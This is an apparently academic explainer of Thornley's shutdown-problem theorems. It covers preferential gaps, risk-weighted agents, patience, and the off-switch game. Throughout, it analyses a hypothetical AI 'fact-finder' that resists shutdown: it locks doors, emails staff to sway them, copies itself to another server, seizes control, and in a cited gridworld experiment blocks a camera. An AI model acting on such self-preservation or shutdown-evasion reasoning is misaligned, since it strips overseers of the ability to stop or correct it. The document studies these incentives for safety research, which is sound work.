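- **Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation:** The agent is indifferent between two lives that differ only in what it did in shutdown-influencing states. It can still care a great deal about whether anyone presses the button.
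- **Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries:** If the agent is indifferent between two prizes, it doesn't mind moving probability from one to the other. Suppose it is indifferent between X and Y. Then a lottery with a 10% chance of X, a 40% chance of Y and a 50% chance of Z is as good as one with chances of 30%, 20% and 50%.
- **Transitivity:** If the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
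- **Better Chances:** The agent prefers X to Y if and only if it prefers a higher chance of X, with Y otherwise, to a lower chance of X, with Y otherwise.

Backward Induction requires less than its name suggests. The agent needs to look only one step ahead, and its predictions can be wrong. The agent can also care about its past and its own actions, because the lotteries are over whole lives, which include both.

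Besides the six assumptions he counts, Thornley's framework assumes that an agent never picks an action if it prefers another available one.

Philosophers have disputed several of these conditions. Thorstad lists critics of Backward Induction, Transitivity and Option Set Independence, and of the stronger condition behind Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries, though he doesn't press their objections himself.

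### The proof

Suppose the fact-finder will end with four facts if somebody presses the button tonight and ten if nobody does, and that it prefers ten to four.

1. There are three versions of the life with four facts: one in which the agent locked the door, one in which it did nothing, and one in which it emailed the staff something alarming to make them press. By Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, the agent is indifferent between all three. It is also indifferent between the three versions of the life with ten facts.
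2. By Transitivity, its preference for ten facts over four holds whichever versions we compare. In particular, it prefers ten facts after Leave to four facts after Leave.
3. By Better Chances, it prefers a 0.9 chance of ten facts after Leave to a 0.5 chance. Nobody is offering it that 0.9 chance, which combines the lives that follow Leave with the odds that follow Prevent. But the agent is indifferent between this imaginary lottery and the one that Prevent really gives, because they differ only in which version of each life the agent gets. This uses Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries. So, by Transitivity, it prefers the lottery from Prevent to the lottery from Leave. The same reasoning shows that it prefers Prevent to Cause, which offers only a 0.1 chance of ten facts.
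4. By Backward Induction, these are the lotteries that the agent takes its actions to give. It therefore prefers Prevent to both alternatives and reliably picks it.

If the agent would rather stop with four facts, the same steps lead it to pick Cause. The proof also works when the agent doesn't know how many facts it will end up with. Staying on and shutting down are then lotteries over lives, and Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries extends the first step from single lives to these lotteries.

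The argument relies on Option Set Independence throughout, which makes the assumption easy to miss. The third step compares a lottery the agent can choose with one it can't. If the agent's preferences changed with the options available, we might learn nothing about its actual choice from its ranking of the unavailable lottery.

An agent loses nothing by interfering, so one that prefers staying on even slightly will pick Prevent as reliably as one that strongly prefers it.

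Better Chances also works in reverse. Suppose the agent had no preference between stopping with four facts and going on to ten. If it preferred Prevent to Leave, we could run the third step backwards to show that it preferred ten facts to four, which contradicts the assumption. So an agent with no preference about the button has no preference between Prevent, Leave and Cause. It might still pick Prevent, because it has to pick something, but it has nothing to gain by doing so.

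### What is more general, and what isn't

Completeness is the most important condition that the First Theorem does not require. Suppose the fact-finder has a preferential gap between discovering ten chemistry facts and twelve facts about medieval history. No utility function represents its preferences, so none of the 2015 theorems covers it. But if it is working on chemistry tonight and prefers ten chemistry facts to four, the First Theorem applies and the fact-finder locks the door. A preferential gap helps to protect the button only if it is between stopping and continuing.

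The First Theorem also does not assume Independence, the condition that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, never changes which of them the agent prefers. Thornley assumes only two of its consequences, Better Chances and Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries. This generalises the theorem less than it seems to, because any agent that satisfies the second condition and has complete, transitive and continuous preferences is an expected utility maximiser. (Continuity means, roughly, that tiny changes in probability never cause jumps in how the agent ranks lotteries.) The agents that the First Theorem newly covers are therefore mainly those with incomplete preferences and those with discontinuous preferences, such as an agent that gives one goal absolute priority over another.

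Soares and colleagues showed that a utility function can give an agent an incentive to interfere, meaning that interfering scores higher than a default action. Thornley instead draws a conclusion about behaviour. Given his conditions, and assuming that agents don't pick actions they disprefer, the agent reliably interferes.

The 2015 results are broader in one respect, though, because Theorems 1 and 2 cover agents that lose some utility by interfering. The First Theorem assumes that interfering loses the agent nothing, so a fact-finder that would lose an hour's work by locking the door isn't in a shutdown-influencing state, however strongly it prefers to stay on.

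### Agents that care about risk

One well-known family of agents violates Better Chances, which Thornley plausibly says "seems like a precondition for minimally sensible action under uncertainty".

Many people's choices conflict with expected utility theory. *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude* (Neth 2019) describes the Allais paradox, in which people make two choices. The first is between a million dollars for certain and a gamble with an 89% chance of one million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. The second is between an 11% chance of one million and a 10% chance of five million, with nothing otherwise. Many people take the certain million in the first and the chance of five million in the second. No assignment of utilities to sums of money makes both choices maximise expected utility.

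The philosopher Lara Buchak developed risk-weighted expected utility theory, which allows such choices. An agent of this kind starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting at least that much. For a lottery with two outcomes, the value is:

low + r(chance of high) × (high − low)

If r(p) = p, the agent maximizes ordinary expected utility. If r(p) is smaller than p, the agent is cautious, because it gives less weight to chances of doing better than the minimum. Neth gives the example of Bob, who values money linearly and knows that a coin is fair, but would pay only 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar on heads.

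Suppose the fact-finder is cautious, with r(p) = p², and gets exactly four facts if somebody presses the button and exactly ten if nobody does.

| Action | Chance of ten facts | Expected utility | Risk-weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.9 | 9.4 | 8.86 |
| Leave | 0.5 | 7.0 | 5.50 |
| Cause | 0.1 | 4.6 | 4.06 |

Caution lowers the value of every action but doesn't change their order. This is always true when both outcomes are certain, because r is strictly increasing in Neth's version of the theory, so a higher chance of the better outcome always has a higher value. The First Theorem doesn't strictly cover this agent, because its conditions apply to every lottery and the agent violates some of them elsewhere. But the proof only requires the conditions to hold for the lotteries involved in the choice, which they do here.

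When the outcomes are themselves gambles, however, the agent can be indifferent between two of them and still prefer either one to a coin toss between them. *Risk-taking and tie-breaking* (Doody 2023) describes two bets on a horse race. One pays 4 with a probability of 1/4 and 2 otherwise. The other pays 3 with a probability of 3/4 and 1 otherwise. With r(p) = p², each bet is worth 2.125, so the agent is indifferent between them. If it lets a fair coin decide, it is certain to get at least 1, and has a 7/8 chance of at least 2, a 1/2 chance of at least 3 and a 1/8 chance of 4. The coin toss is therefore worth 1 + 49/64 + 16/64 + 1/64, or about 2.03, which is less than either bet is worth.

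Doody uses this as an objection to the theory, since tossing a coin seems a good way to break a tie. This also violates Better Chances, because the agent prefers getting one bet for certain to a 50/50 chance of either bet, even though it doesn't prefer that bet to the other.

An agent like this might seem to escape the First Theorem. Suppose staying on gives the fact-finder the first bet and shutting down gives it the second, perhaps because it doesn't know how much of its work the staff will keep. The table below gives the values for this cautious agent and for a risk-loving one with r(p) = 2p − p², which is also indifferent between the bets.

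| Action | Chance of a press | Cautious agent | Risk-loving agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent | 0.1 | **2.09** | 2.91 |
| Leave | 0.5 | 2.03 | **2.97** |
| Cause | 0.9 | **2.09** | 2.91 |

The cautious agent has no preference about whether the button gets pressed, but it prefers both kinds of interference to leaving the button alone. It dislikes not knowing which bet it will get, and Leave makes that most uncertain. Violating Better Chances has made things worse, because under the First Theorem's conditions, an agent with no preference between staying on and shutting down would have had no reason to interfere.

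The risk-loving agent leaves the button alone only because the staff happen to be equally likely to press it or not. If the chance of a press were 0.1 after Leave and 0.5 after Cause, the agent would pick Cause because the outcome would be more uncertain, so its love of risk is not a reliable basis for safety.

A more extreme agent judges every lottery by its worst possible outcome. Doody's statement of the theory allows r to be flat in places, and this agent is the case where r(p) is 0 for every p below 1. (*Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) extends the theory in another way that can also incorporate preferences about worst outcomes.) With a press probability of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9, the worst outcome is four facts, so the agent has no preference between Prevent, Leave and Cause. But it would use a lock that reduced the chance of a press to exactly zero. It would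 also be very bad at its job, because it would see no point in raising its chance of a discovery from 50% to 99%.

The theorem needs Thornley's version of Better Chances, which is stricter than Thorstad's restatement. In Thorstad's version, an agent that weakly prefers X to Y must weakly prefer a higher chance of X to a lower one. An agent that judges lotteries by their worst outcome meets this version and the other five conditions, but it doesn't reliably pick Prevent.

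Risk-weighted agents are an exception to the First Theorem as stated, but they don't offer much of an escape. Those with a strictly increasing r behave as the theorem predicts when the outcomes are certain. When the outcomes are gambles, whether they interfere depends on details of the odds that are unrelated to what the staff want.

### An agent that doesn't care about the button

The First Theorem applies only to agents that prefer one state of the button to the other, so designers might try to build an agent that lacks this preference. It would want to discover facts but not care whether it shuts down tonight or next week. Such an agent could meet all six conditions and still have no reason to interfere in a shutdown-influencing state.

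Thornley's Second Theorem limits how far this can go. It has three conditions: Option Set Independence, Transitivity and Completeness. Suppose an agent meets all three and lacks a preference between two lotteries, X and Y. Then:

1. It prefers to Y anything that it prefers to X.
2. It prefers Y to anything that it likes less than X.
3. It prefers to X anything that it prefers to Y.
4. It prefers X to anything that it likes less than Y.

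The proof starts from Completeness, which rules out preferential gaps, so the agent must be indifferent between X and Y. Let X+ be a lottery that it prefers to X. It weakly prefers X+ to X and X to Y, so by Transitivity it weakly prefers X+ to Y. If it also weakly preferred Y to X+, then by Transitivity it would weakly prefer X to X+, which contradicts its preference for X+ over X. So it prefers X+ to Y. The other three parts work the same way. As before, Option Set Independence lets us talk about what the agent prefers without listing the other available options.

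This proof says nothing about buttons, and economists will recognise it as a basic fact about rankings. Its importance lies in what it implies for an agent with a job to do. Thornley asks us to imagine an agent that can live a short life or a long one and can discover between zero and five facts in either. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer when the two lives are the same length:

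- Short lives: 5 facts is better than 4, which is better than 3, and so on down to 0.
- Long lives: 5 facts is better than 4, which is better than 3, and so on down to 0.

Six short lives and six long ones make 36 pairs of a short life and a long one. The designers would like the agent to have no preference within any pair. But if it lacks a preference between the short life with three facts and the long life with three facts, it must have preferences in other pairs. It prefers a long life with four facts to a long life with three, so by the Second Theorem it also prefers the long life with four facts to the short life with three. Likewise, it prefers the short life with three facts to a long life with two. For each short life, the agent can therefore lack a preference with respect to at most one long life, so it has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

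There can be at most six pairs without a preference, and many agents will have fewer. Suppose an agent needs two extra facts to make up for a long life. Then it has no preference between the short life with no facts and the long life with two, and so on up to the short life with three facts and the long life with five, which makes four pairs. An agent that ranks every long life above every short one has no such pairs.

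The count alone doesn't show which option the agent prefers in each pair or how often each pair comes up. Both are fairly clear, though, for an agent that cares only about its total number of facts. If it never loses facts, it will end a long life with at least as many as if it had stopped early, so only 21 of the 36 pairs can occur. The totals are equal in six of these, and the agent prefers the long life in the other 15. This agent therefore prefers to stay on whenever it expects to discover anything more.

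The Second Theorem also shows, without assuming a utility function, why a fixed payoff for shutdown soon becomes wrong. Stopping tonight can't be exactly as good as both continuing to one total and continuing to a different one.

### Discrimination and shutdownability

The result depends on the agent caring about each extra fact. If it cared less about such differences, for example by treating some totals as equally good whatever the length of the life, it could lack a preference in more of the pairs.

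| Totals it treats as equally good | Most pairs without a preference | Fewest pairs with one |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 36 | 0 |
| 0 to 2, and 3 to 5 | 18 | 18 |
| 0 and 1, 2 and 3, 4 and 5 | 12 | 24 |
| None | 6 | 30 |

If the agent sorts lives of each length into k equally large groups, it can lack a preference in at most one pair of lives in k. An agent that distinguishes a hundred such levels of success will therefore have a preference in at least 99% of the pairs. An agent that never has a preference doesn't discriminate at all, and there is no point in building it. Discrimination thus trades off against shutdownability, because an agent that cares about more differences in its work will more often care whether its shutdown button is pressed.

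Thornley admits that his example is "unduly precise". A useful fact-finder needs only to have many preferences between lives of the same length and to generally prefer more facts. It doesn't need to rank every pair of totals correctly. By the same reasoning, though, an agent with many preferences between lives of the same length will still have many between lives of different lengths. What counts as "many" and whether useful agents need that many preferences are both matters of judgement.

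The agent in the second row of the table looks like a possible compromise. It has a target of three facts and doesn't care about exceeding it. Many useful jobs have a target, and once the agent has met its own, it seems to have no reason to stay on. It will still have a reason to protect the button until then, but perhaps people could live with that.

But the agent is rarely certain that it has met the target. Suppose it has three facts tonight and is 95% sure that all of them are true. If it kept running, it could check them again and become 99% sure of having three true ones. By Better Chances, it prefers a 99% chance of meeting its target to a 95% chance, so it prefers to keep running and, in a shutdown-influencing state, would lock the door to do so.

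The agent has only two levels of success, but it can distinguish between probabilities of success that are arbitrarily close. Any agent that meets Better Chances will be very sensitive to its chances unless it is indifferent between all outcomes. The Second Theorem covers lotteries as well as single lives, so the matching argument applies to these probabilities too. Giving the agent modest goals therefore helps less than the table suggests.

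### What the two theorems leave open

Together, the two theorems have seven conditions, the six from the First Theorem plus Completeness. A design that keeps the agent useful has to violate one of these conditions or fall outside the model.

One option is to let the agent's preferences depend on what else is available. For example, a polite guest who never takes the biggest slice of cake will choose a small slice over a medium one, but will choose the medium slice when a large one is also available. This guest violates Option Set Independence. Violating the condition is not enough, because a polite fact-finder could still want to stay on. The agent's preferences must change with the options so that stopping is always as good as continuing. Utility indifference does this, and Thornley says it shows some promise, but he points to the failures that Soares and colleagues had already found.

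Another option is to give the agent preferential gaps, which breaks Completeness. This blocks the Second Theorem's proof at its first step, since a lack of preference no longer has to be indifference. In the example, the agent can rank the six short lives among themselves by the number of facts, and the six long lives likewise, and still have no preference in any of the 36 pairs of a short life and a long one. These preferences are transitive, so without Completeness the trade-off between discrimination and shutdownability no longer follows. The First Theorem still holds for agents with gaps, but it implies a reason to interfere only when they prefer one state of the button to the other.

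Training the agent to dislike interfering breaks Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation, so the First Theorem's proof fails at its first step. The Second Theorem still applies, so the agent will usually care whether the button is pressed. Its dislike of interfering must outweigh that preference whenever the two conflict.

The remaining gaps are in the model. In a shutdown-influencing state, a press always shuts the agent down, and the agent can change only the chance of a press. If the fact-finder copies itself to another server and leaves the button alone, it changes what happens after a press, not the chance of one, so the First Theorem doesn't cover this way of avoiding shutdown.

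Thorstad objects that the model also leaves out requests. In practice, people may ask an agent to shut down before it decides what to do about the button, and the request might change its beliefs and preferences. If the fact-finder concludes from the request that continuing would be disastrous, it may prefer to stop, and the First Theorem then predicts that it will help get the button pressed.

Thornley assumes that we can describe the agent as if it had beliefs and preferences, and that it never picks an action when it prefers another available one. A language model may not meet these assumptions if it chooses partly at random or if its behaviour changes with the wording of a prompt. The First Theorem also doesn't cover an agent that acts on its preferences only 90% of the time, though such an agent could still be dangerous.

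Finally, interfering with the button usually takes time, energy and computing power that the agent could use for its work. If the agent always lost more this way than it could gain by controlling its button, it could care about the button and still leave it alone. Whether the loss would be greater depends on how much the agent is willing to give up now for later results.

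## Patience and the cost of interfering: the Third Theorem

An agent that prefers to stay on might still leave its shutdown button alone because interfering would set back its work too much. Thornley calls such losses "resource-preserving reasons" for leaving the button alone. To see how much protection they give, he drops the First Theorem's assumption that interfering uses no resources. Roughly, his Third Theorem shows that the more patient an agent is, meaning the more willing it is to accept less now for more later, the more it will give up to control its button. An agent also needs some patience to be useful.

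### Lives as lists of numbers

Thornley gives each timestep a utility, a number that measures how well the agent achieves its goals during that step. For the fact-finder, this can be the number of facts it discovers. A life can then be written as a list. For example, in ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩, the agent discovers six facts in the first step and two in the second, then shuts down in the third because somebody presses the button.

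In the 2015 theorems, each utility is assigned to a whole outcome, and the agent maximises the average utility. Here each number applies to a single step, and the agent doesn't have to add the numbers up.

Thornley assumes Pareto Indifference, which says that the agent is indifferent between two lives if they have the same utility at every step and the button press comes at the same step. This assumption lets a list of utilities stand for a whole life, even though the list leaves out most of what happens in it. An agent that dislikes tampering for its own sake may violate this condition, so that dislike is a separate escape.

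### What counts as patience

A perfectly patient agent doesn't care when it receives utility. It is indifferent between ⟨1, 0, 3, 4, shutdown⟩ and ⟨0, 3, 4, 1, shutdown⟩ because they contain the same utilities in a different order.

The theorem requires much less than this. Take a life ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩, where i is the utility at an early step and j is the utility at a later one. The letters a, b and c stand for whatever comes before, between and after, and any of them can be empty. An agent has Minimal Patience if, for at least one such life and some amount e above zero, there are numbers k and l that give it both of these preferences:

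- It prefers ⟨a, i − e, b, j + ke, c⟩ to ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩, so it would give up e early to gain ke later.
- It prefers ⟨a, i, b, j, c⟩ to ⟨a, i + e, b, j − le, c⟩, so it would turn down an early gain of e that meant losing le later.

Patience is the same pair of preferences for a particular choice of all the letters. Thornley argues that a useful agent must satisfy it for many choices, with k and l not too large. An agent without even Minimal Patience would care only about the next step. Since every action starts a new step, he expects such an agent would seem to us to be "flailing wildly".

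Time discounting is a simple way to model impatience. The agent multiplies the next step's utility by a weight between 0 and 1, the following step's utility by the square of that weight, and so on. With a weight of 0.5, a fact next step counts for half as much as a fact now, so the agent gives up one fact now only if k, the number it gets next step in return, is above 2. The threshold is about 1.11 with a weight of 0.9 and 10 with a weight of 0.1.

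### The proof

Suppose an agent prefers ⟨8, 13⟩ to ⟨10, 10⟩, and ⟨10, 10⟩ to ⟨12, 7⟩. It is therefore patient, with e = 2 and k = l = 1.5. Now compare ⟨10, 10⟩ with ⟨10, shutdown⟩, where somebody presses the button before the agent can do anything in the second step. Completeness rules out a preferential gap, so there are three cases:

1. **The agent prefers to continue.** It prefers ⟨8, 13⟩ to ⟨10, 10⟩ and ⟨10, 10⟩ to ⟨10, shutdown⟩. By Transitivity, it prefers ⟨8, 13⟩ to ⟨10, shutdown⟩. It would accept 8 instead of 10 in the first step to avoid the shutdown and get 13 in the second.
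2. **The agent prefers to stop.** It prefers ⟨10, shutdown⟩ to ⟨10, 10⟩ and ⟨10, 10⟩ to ⟨12, 7⟩. By Transitivity, it prefers ⟨10, shutdown⟩ to ⟨12, 7⟩. It would accept 10 instead of 12 in the first step to bring about the shutdown.
3. **The agent is indifferent.** Transitivity then gives both results. The agent prefers ⟨8, 13⟩ to ⟨10, shutdown⟩, and it prefers ⟨10, shutdown⟩ to ⟨12, 7⟩.

The general proof replaces these numbers with letters. The Third Theorem covers any agent that satisfies Option Set Independence, Pareto Indifference, Completeness and Transitivity. For every choice of letters for which the agent is patient, at least one of these holds:

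- It prefers ⟨a, i − e, b, j + ke, c⟩ to ⟨a, i, b, shutdown⟩.
- It prefers ⟨a, i, b, shutdown⟩ to ⟨a, i + e, b, j − le, c⟩.

So making an agent indifferent between stopping and one way of continuing doesn't help. As with the seventh fact, the indifference disappears as soon as that way of continuing becomes slightly better or worse, and a patient agent will then give something up to get the option it prefers.

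The theorem doesn't assume Better Chances or Backward Induction, because the lives it compares involve no chance. It therefore covers agents with unusual attitudes to risk. It still doesn't cover utility indifference, because that design violates Option Set Independence.

### Fifty facts now or 101 later

In Thornley's example, the fact-finder can discover 50 facts now and none next step, or none now and 101 next step. He thinks that an agent must prefer the 101 facts to meet even a low standard of usefulness. He also supposes that it is indifferent between shutting down at once and running for one more step in which it discovers nothing. Then:

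- It prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩.
- It is indifferent between ⟨50, 0, shutdown⟩ and ⟨50, shutdown⟩.
- By Transitivity, it prefers ⟨0, 101, shutdown⟩ to ⟨50, shutdown⟩.

The agent would therefore lock the door to avoid a shutdown at the second step, even if doing so used up everything it needed to discover 50 facts now.

If the agent discounts the next step by a fixed weight, the most it would give up is 101 times that weight:

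| Weight on the next step | Facts it would give up now |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 10 |
| 0.5 | about 50 |
| 0.9 | about 91 |

An agent meets Thornley's low standard if its weight is above 50/101, or about 0.495. So even the least patient agent that meets it would give up 50 facts to avoid the shutdown. Locking the door is an investment, like building a better microscope, because the agent loses some facts now and gains more later. An agent too impatient to lock the door will also turn down a microscope that offers the same return.

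### From preferences to interference

The theorem proves that agents have certain preferences between lives. Thornley interprets this to mean that they will spend resources on controlling their buttons, though he says only that the theorem "suggests" it. A list of utilities doesn't record why the agent discovered fewer facts in some step. To interfere, the agent must also have a way to use those resources to control the button and believe that this will work.

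Interference also rarely guarantees the outcome. Suppose the fact-finder maximises expected utility with a weight of 0.9, and that locking the door cuts the chance of a press from 50% to 10%. It would then give up at most 0.4 × 0.9 × 101, or about 36 facts, instead of 91. With a weight of 0.5, it would give up only about 20, so it wouldn't lock the door if that meant giving up 50 facts.

The agent's sacrifice in the theorem may also gain it more than survival. In the proof above, the agent gives up 2 units and gets a second step worth 13 rather than 10. If it only barely prefers ⟨10, 10⟩ to ⟨10, shutdown⟩, it might refuse ⟨8, 10⟩, where it would give up 2 units only to survive. Minimal Patience guarantees only one case in which the agent would make a sacrifice like the one in the proof. Thornley's claim that there will be many depends on useful agents being patient in many situations, which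 seems plausible because most long projects involve giving something up at the start.

Other results concern what agents do, but they need stronger assumptions. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019) studies agents that maximise reward. In one of its examples, agents that don't discount the future tend to avoid a state they can never leave, such as shutdown, under most reward functions. The proof covers only agents with no discounting, and the paper leaves extending it to very slight discounting for future work.

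Thorstad describes a related result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They take a reward function that makes shutting down the best choice in some new situation, and swap the reward for being off with the reward for a state that the agent can keep returning to. If the agent is patient enough, shutting down is no longer the best choice. Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function that fits the training data. If there are many states the agent can return to, most agents that are patient enough will then avoid shutdown.

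Thorstad rejects the assumption of equal likelihood. He argues that a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes probably won't steal an albino snake just because its training didn't include one. He is probably right about current models, but his objection doesn't affect the Third Theorem, which makes no assumption about which goals training is likely to produce.

### The price of impatience

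One response is to build impatient agents, for example by giving the fact-finder more reward for facts it discovers early. Thornley says this "seems promising", and his theorem doesn't rule it out. An agent with no patience violates Minimal Patience, and one with a little patience would give up only a little to control its button. But impatience also makes agents less useful.

A simple model by Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, helps to show how much less. The agent earns one unit of reward per step, and at each step there is a fixed chance p that people shut it down for good. It can take control from them at any time. Doing so uses up a step and costs it a further C units, but then it runs forever. If γ is the weight on the next step, the agent takes control whenever C is below:

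γ/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p))

The first term is the value of running safely from the next step onwards. The second is the value of carrying on with the risk of shutdown.

The table gives this threshold for three of Saklakov's cases. The last column separately measures how useful the agent would be if nobody ever shut it down. It gives the number of steps the agent would work for no reward in order to double its reward in every later step.

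| Weight on the next step | Chance of shutdown per step | Most it would pay for control | Steps it would invest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 | 68 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.74 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 50% | nothing | 1 at most |

In this model, an agent with a weight of 0.5 never takes control, however likely a shutdown is. Everything after the current step is worth only one unit to it, and taking control uses up a step also worth one unit. For the same reason, it is indifferent about investing a single step to double its output forever, which would make it useless for most research.

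The model assumes that taking control always works, so it probably overstates how much agents would give up to take control. The weights are also hard to interpret without knowing how long a step is. With a weight of 0.99, a reward loses half its value after about 69 steps, which is just over a minute if the agent acts once a second and about ten weeks if it acts once a day.

Impatience also does more to prevent long-term schemes than to prevent last-minute resistance. With a weight of 0.5, discovering 101 facts ten steps from now is worth about a tenth of a fact today, so the fact-finder won't do much to prepare for a shutdown that far off. But if the staff are about to press the button, it would still give up about 50 facts to stop them.

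### Short-sighted agents that can still plan

An agent's usefulness depends less on its patience if its foresight comes from another source. Hudson's corrigibility transformation gives later rewards a weight of 0 without making the agent worse at its job, because the reward for each action is already a long-run prediction.

Zero patience doesn't make this agent safe by itself. Without the free option to refuse shutdown, it would still lock the door whenever that raised the prediction. But Hudson proves that zero patience is necessary for one kind of safety. If an agent has a rich enough choice of actions, and its goal never gives it a reason to avoid being stopped partway through an action, then it must care only about the current step.

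In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) get the foresight from an overseer instead. They train the agent to maximise only its immediate reward, which includes the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The agent would then have no incentive to lock the door for the sake of what happens later, unless the overseer approved of locking it.

One experiment in a study of how agents exploit badly specified rewards closely resembles the shutdown problem. An agent on a small grid earned 1 for pushing a box into a hole and lost 0.01 per step. A camera watched the hole and ended the episode when it saw a box go in. Agents that planned far enough ahead used one box to block the camera, then pushed both boxes into the hole. They used early steps to keep the episode from ending, the kind of behaviour Thornley worries about. Agents that optimised only the current step didn't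 do this.

When Farquhar and colleagues made the estimates of future usefulness less accurate, the agents had to plan further ahead to perform well. Even with very inaccurate estimates, though, some planning horizons were long enough for the agents to do the task but too short for them to block the camera. At least in this small setting, an agent could be patient enough to be useful without interfering.

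A drawback of this approach is that the agent learns only plans that the overseer can recognise as good. Farquhar and colleagues say it would be hard to get a move like AlphaGo's "Move 37" this way, which top Go players first took for a blunder. They don't recommend the method for current systems. They also warn that it removes only training's incentive for long-term scheming, and an agent might still scheme for other reasons.

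### Keeping interference expensive

Thornley's key question about impatient agents is whether people can ensure that interfering with the button always requires a bigger sacrifice than the agent would make. If they could, the agent could still be fairly useful. With a weight of 0.5, the fact-finder would give up 40 facts now to build an instrument that discovers 101 facts next step, but it wouldn't give up 60 facts to lock the door. So people don't need to make the agent reject every investment, as long as interfering with the button is a worse investment than its ordinary work.

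This may be hard to arrange, because some ways of interfering take very little effort. The fact-finder could write the staff a reassuring email in a few seconds. Interfering might even bring a benefit of its own. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) points out that an agent might find another use for its shutdown button's physical or computational resources. If the fact-finder could turn the button's hardware into extra memory that helped it straight away, it would have a reason to do so even if it had no patience.

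The amount the agent would give up also changes, rising without limit in Saklakov's model as the agent becomes more patient. With a 1% chance of shutdown per step, raising the weight from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the maximum from 48.75 to about 908 units.

The amount the agent would give up also depends on how likely a shutdown is. With a weight of 0.99, it would give up only about 8 units if the chance of shutdown were 0.1% per step, but 98 if shutdown were certain after the current step. A cost of 50 units would therefore deter it on most days, but not once the staff had decided to press the button. To rely on costs alone, people would have to keep them above the most the agent would give up in any situation, including ones they hadn't foreseen. An agent with suitable preferential gaps might be unwilling to give up anything, in which case even a very small cost would be enough.

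## Agents that learn from being asked to shut down

The fact-finder locks its door because a press of the shutdown button would end its work without giving it any information relevant to its goal. It might behave differently if its goal were to do what people want and it was unsure what that was. Staff who reach for the button probably know of something wrong with what it is doing, so leaving them able to stop it should serve that goal.

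This escape is attractive because the agent would leave the button alone for the same reason people want one. The agent needs no compensation for shutting down and no special dislike of tampering, and it can be as patient as its work requires.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this idea into a small model with a robot and a person. The robot has a plan that is worth some amount U to the person. The person knows U but can't simply write it down for the robot, which has only probabilities to go on. The robot wants the person to do as well as possible, and it has three options:

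- It can disable its off switch and go ahead, which is worth U.
- It can propose the plan and leave the person free to switch it off. This is worth U if the person lets it go ahead and 0 otherwise.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the fact-finder plans to search hospital records for a drug's side effects. It thinks the staff are equally likely to see the search as a useful discovery, worth 10, or as a breach of privacy, worth −10. If it disables the switch and goes ahead, it expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0. If it leaves the switch alone and the staff stop it only when the plan is bad, it expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5.

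Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person always decides correctly, the robot never does better by disabling the switch or by switching itself off. If the robot thinks its plan could be either good or bad, it does strictly better by leaving the choice to the person. Greater confidence in the plan weakens this incentive but doesn't remove it while any doubt remains. If the fact-finder were 99% sure its plan was good, leaving the switch alone would be worth 9.9 and disabling it 9.8.

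The robot has a reason to keep its off switch only if the person's decision to use it is related to the value of the robot's plan. If lightning triggered the switch instead, and was as likely to strike during a good plan as during a bad one, the robot would learn nothing about its plan from being switched off and would have no reason to keep the switch.

### Why the First Theorem doesn't apply

An expected utility maximiser that learns from being asked to shut down can meet all six conditions of Thornley's First Theorem. It prefers carrying out a good plan to shutting down, but it can still leave the shutdown button alone because it isn't in a shutdown-influencing state, which Thornley defines as one where the agent's action changes only the chance that the button will be pressed.

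In the off-switch game, interfering with the switch also changes how much the agent can expect its plan to be worth if nobody presses it. If the fact-finder continues after the staff were free to object, its plan is good and worth 10. If it continues after disabling the switch, its plan is worth 0 on average, because the staff had no chance to stop a bad one. The first step of Thornley's proof, which shows that the agent is indifferent between these two ways of continuing, therefore fails here.

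The 2015 theorems cover this agent, but they don't imply that it will prefer to disable the switch. An agent prefers to prevent a press only if the payoff for shutdown is below (v − k) − qk/d. Here v, the value of continuing after leaving the switch alone, is 10. If the agent disables the switch, it loses information, which lowers that value by k = 10. The chance of no press, q, is 0.5, and disabling the switch raises it by d = 0.5. The threshold is therefore −10, and shutdown is worth 0, so the agent does not prefer to prevent a press.

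Thornley's other theorems don't close the escape either. The agent still prefers some long lives to some short ones and would give something up now for a good enough future. But those theorems compare options whose value to the agent is settled, and here the agent learns from the staff's decision which kind of future it faces. Critics have therefore concentrated on the model's assumptions.

### People who make mistakes

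One assumption is that the person always decides correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drop it themselves, using the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car knows what it should do and the toddler doesn't, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. They prove that an agent that is certain of a plan's value has a reason to disable its switch unless the person is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result for a person with limited reasoning ability.

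Suppose the fact-finder is 80% sure its plan is good, and the staff make the wrong decision with probability e, whether the plan is good or bad. Disabling the switch is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. Leaving it alone is worth 0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 10 = 8 − 10e. So the fact-finder stops deferring once the staff are wrong more than one time in five. When gains and losses are the same size, an agent that expects its plan to be good defers only while the staff's error rate is below the agent's chance of being wrong.

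| Confidence that the plan is good | Disable the switch | Leave it to staff who never err | Highest error rate at which it defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 50% |
| 80% | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

A more capable agent will often have good reason to be more confident, and a more confident agent will tolerate less human error.

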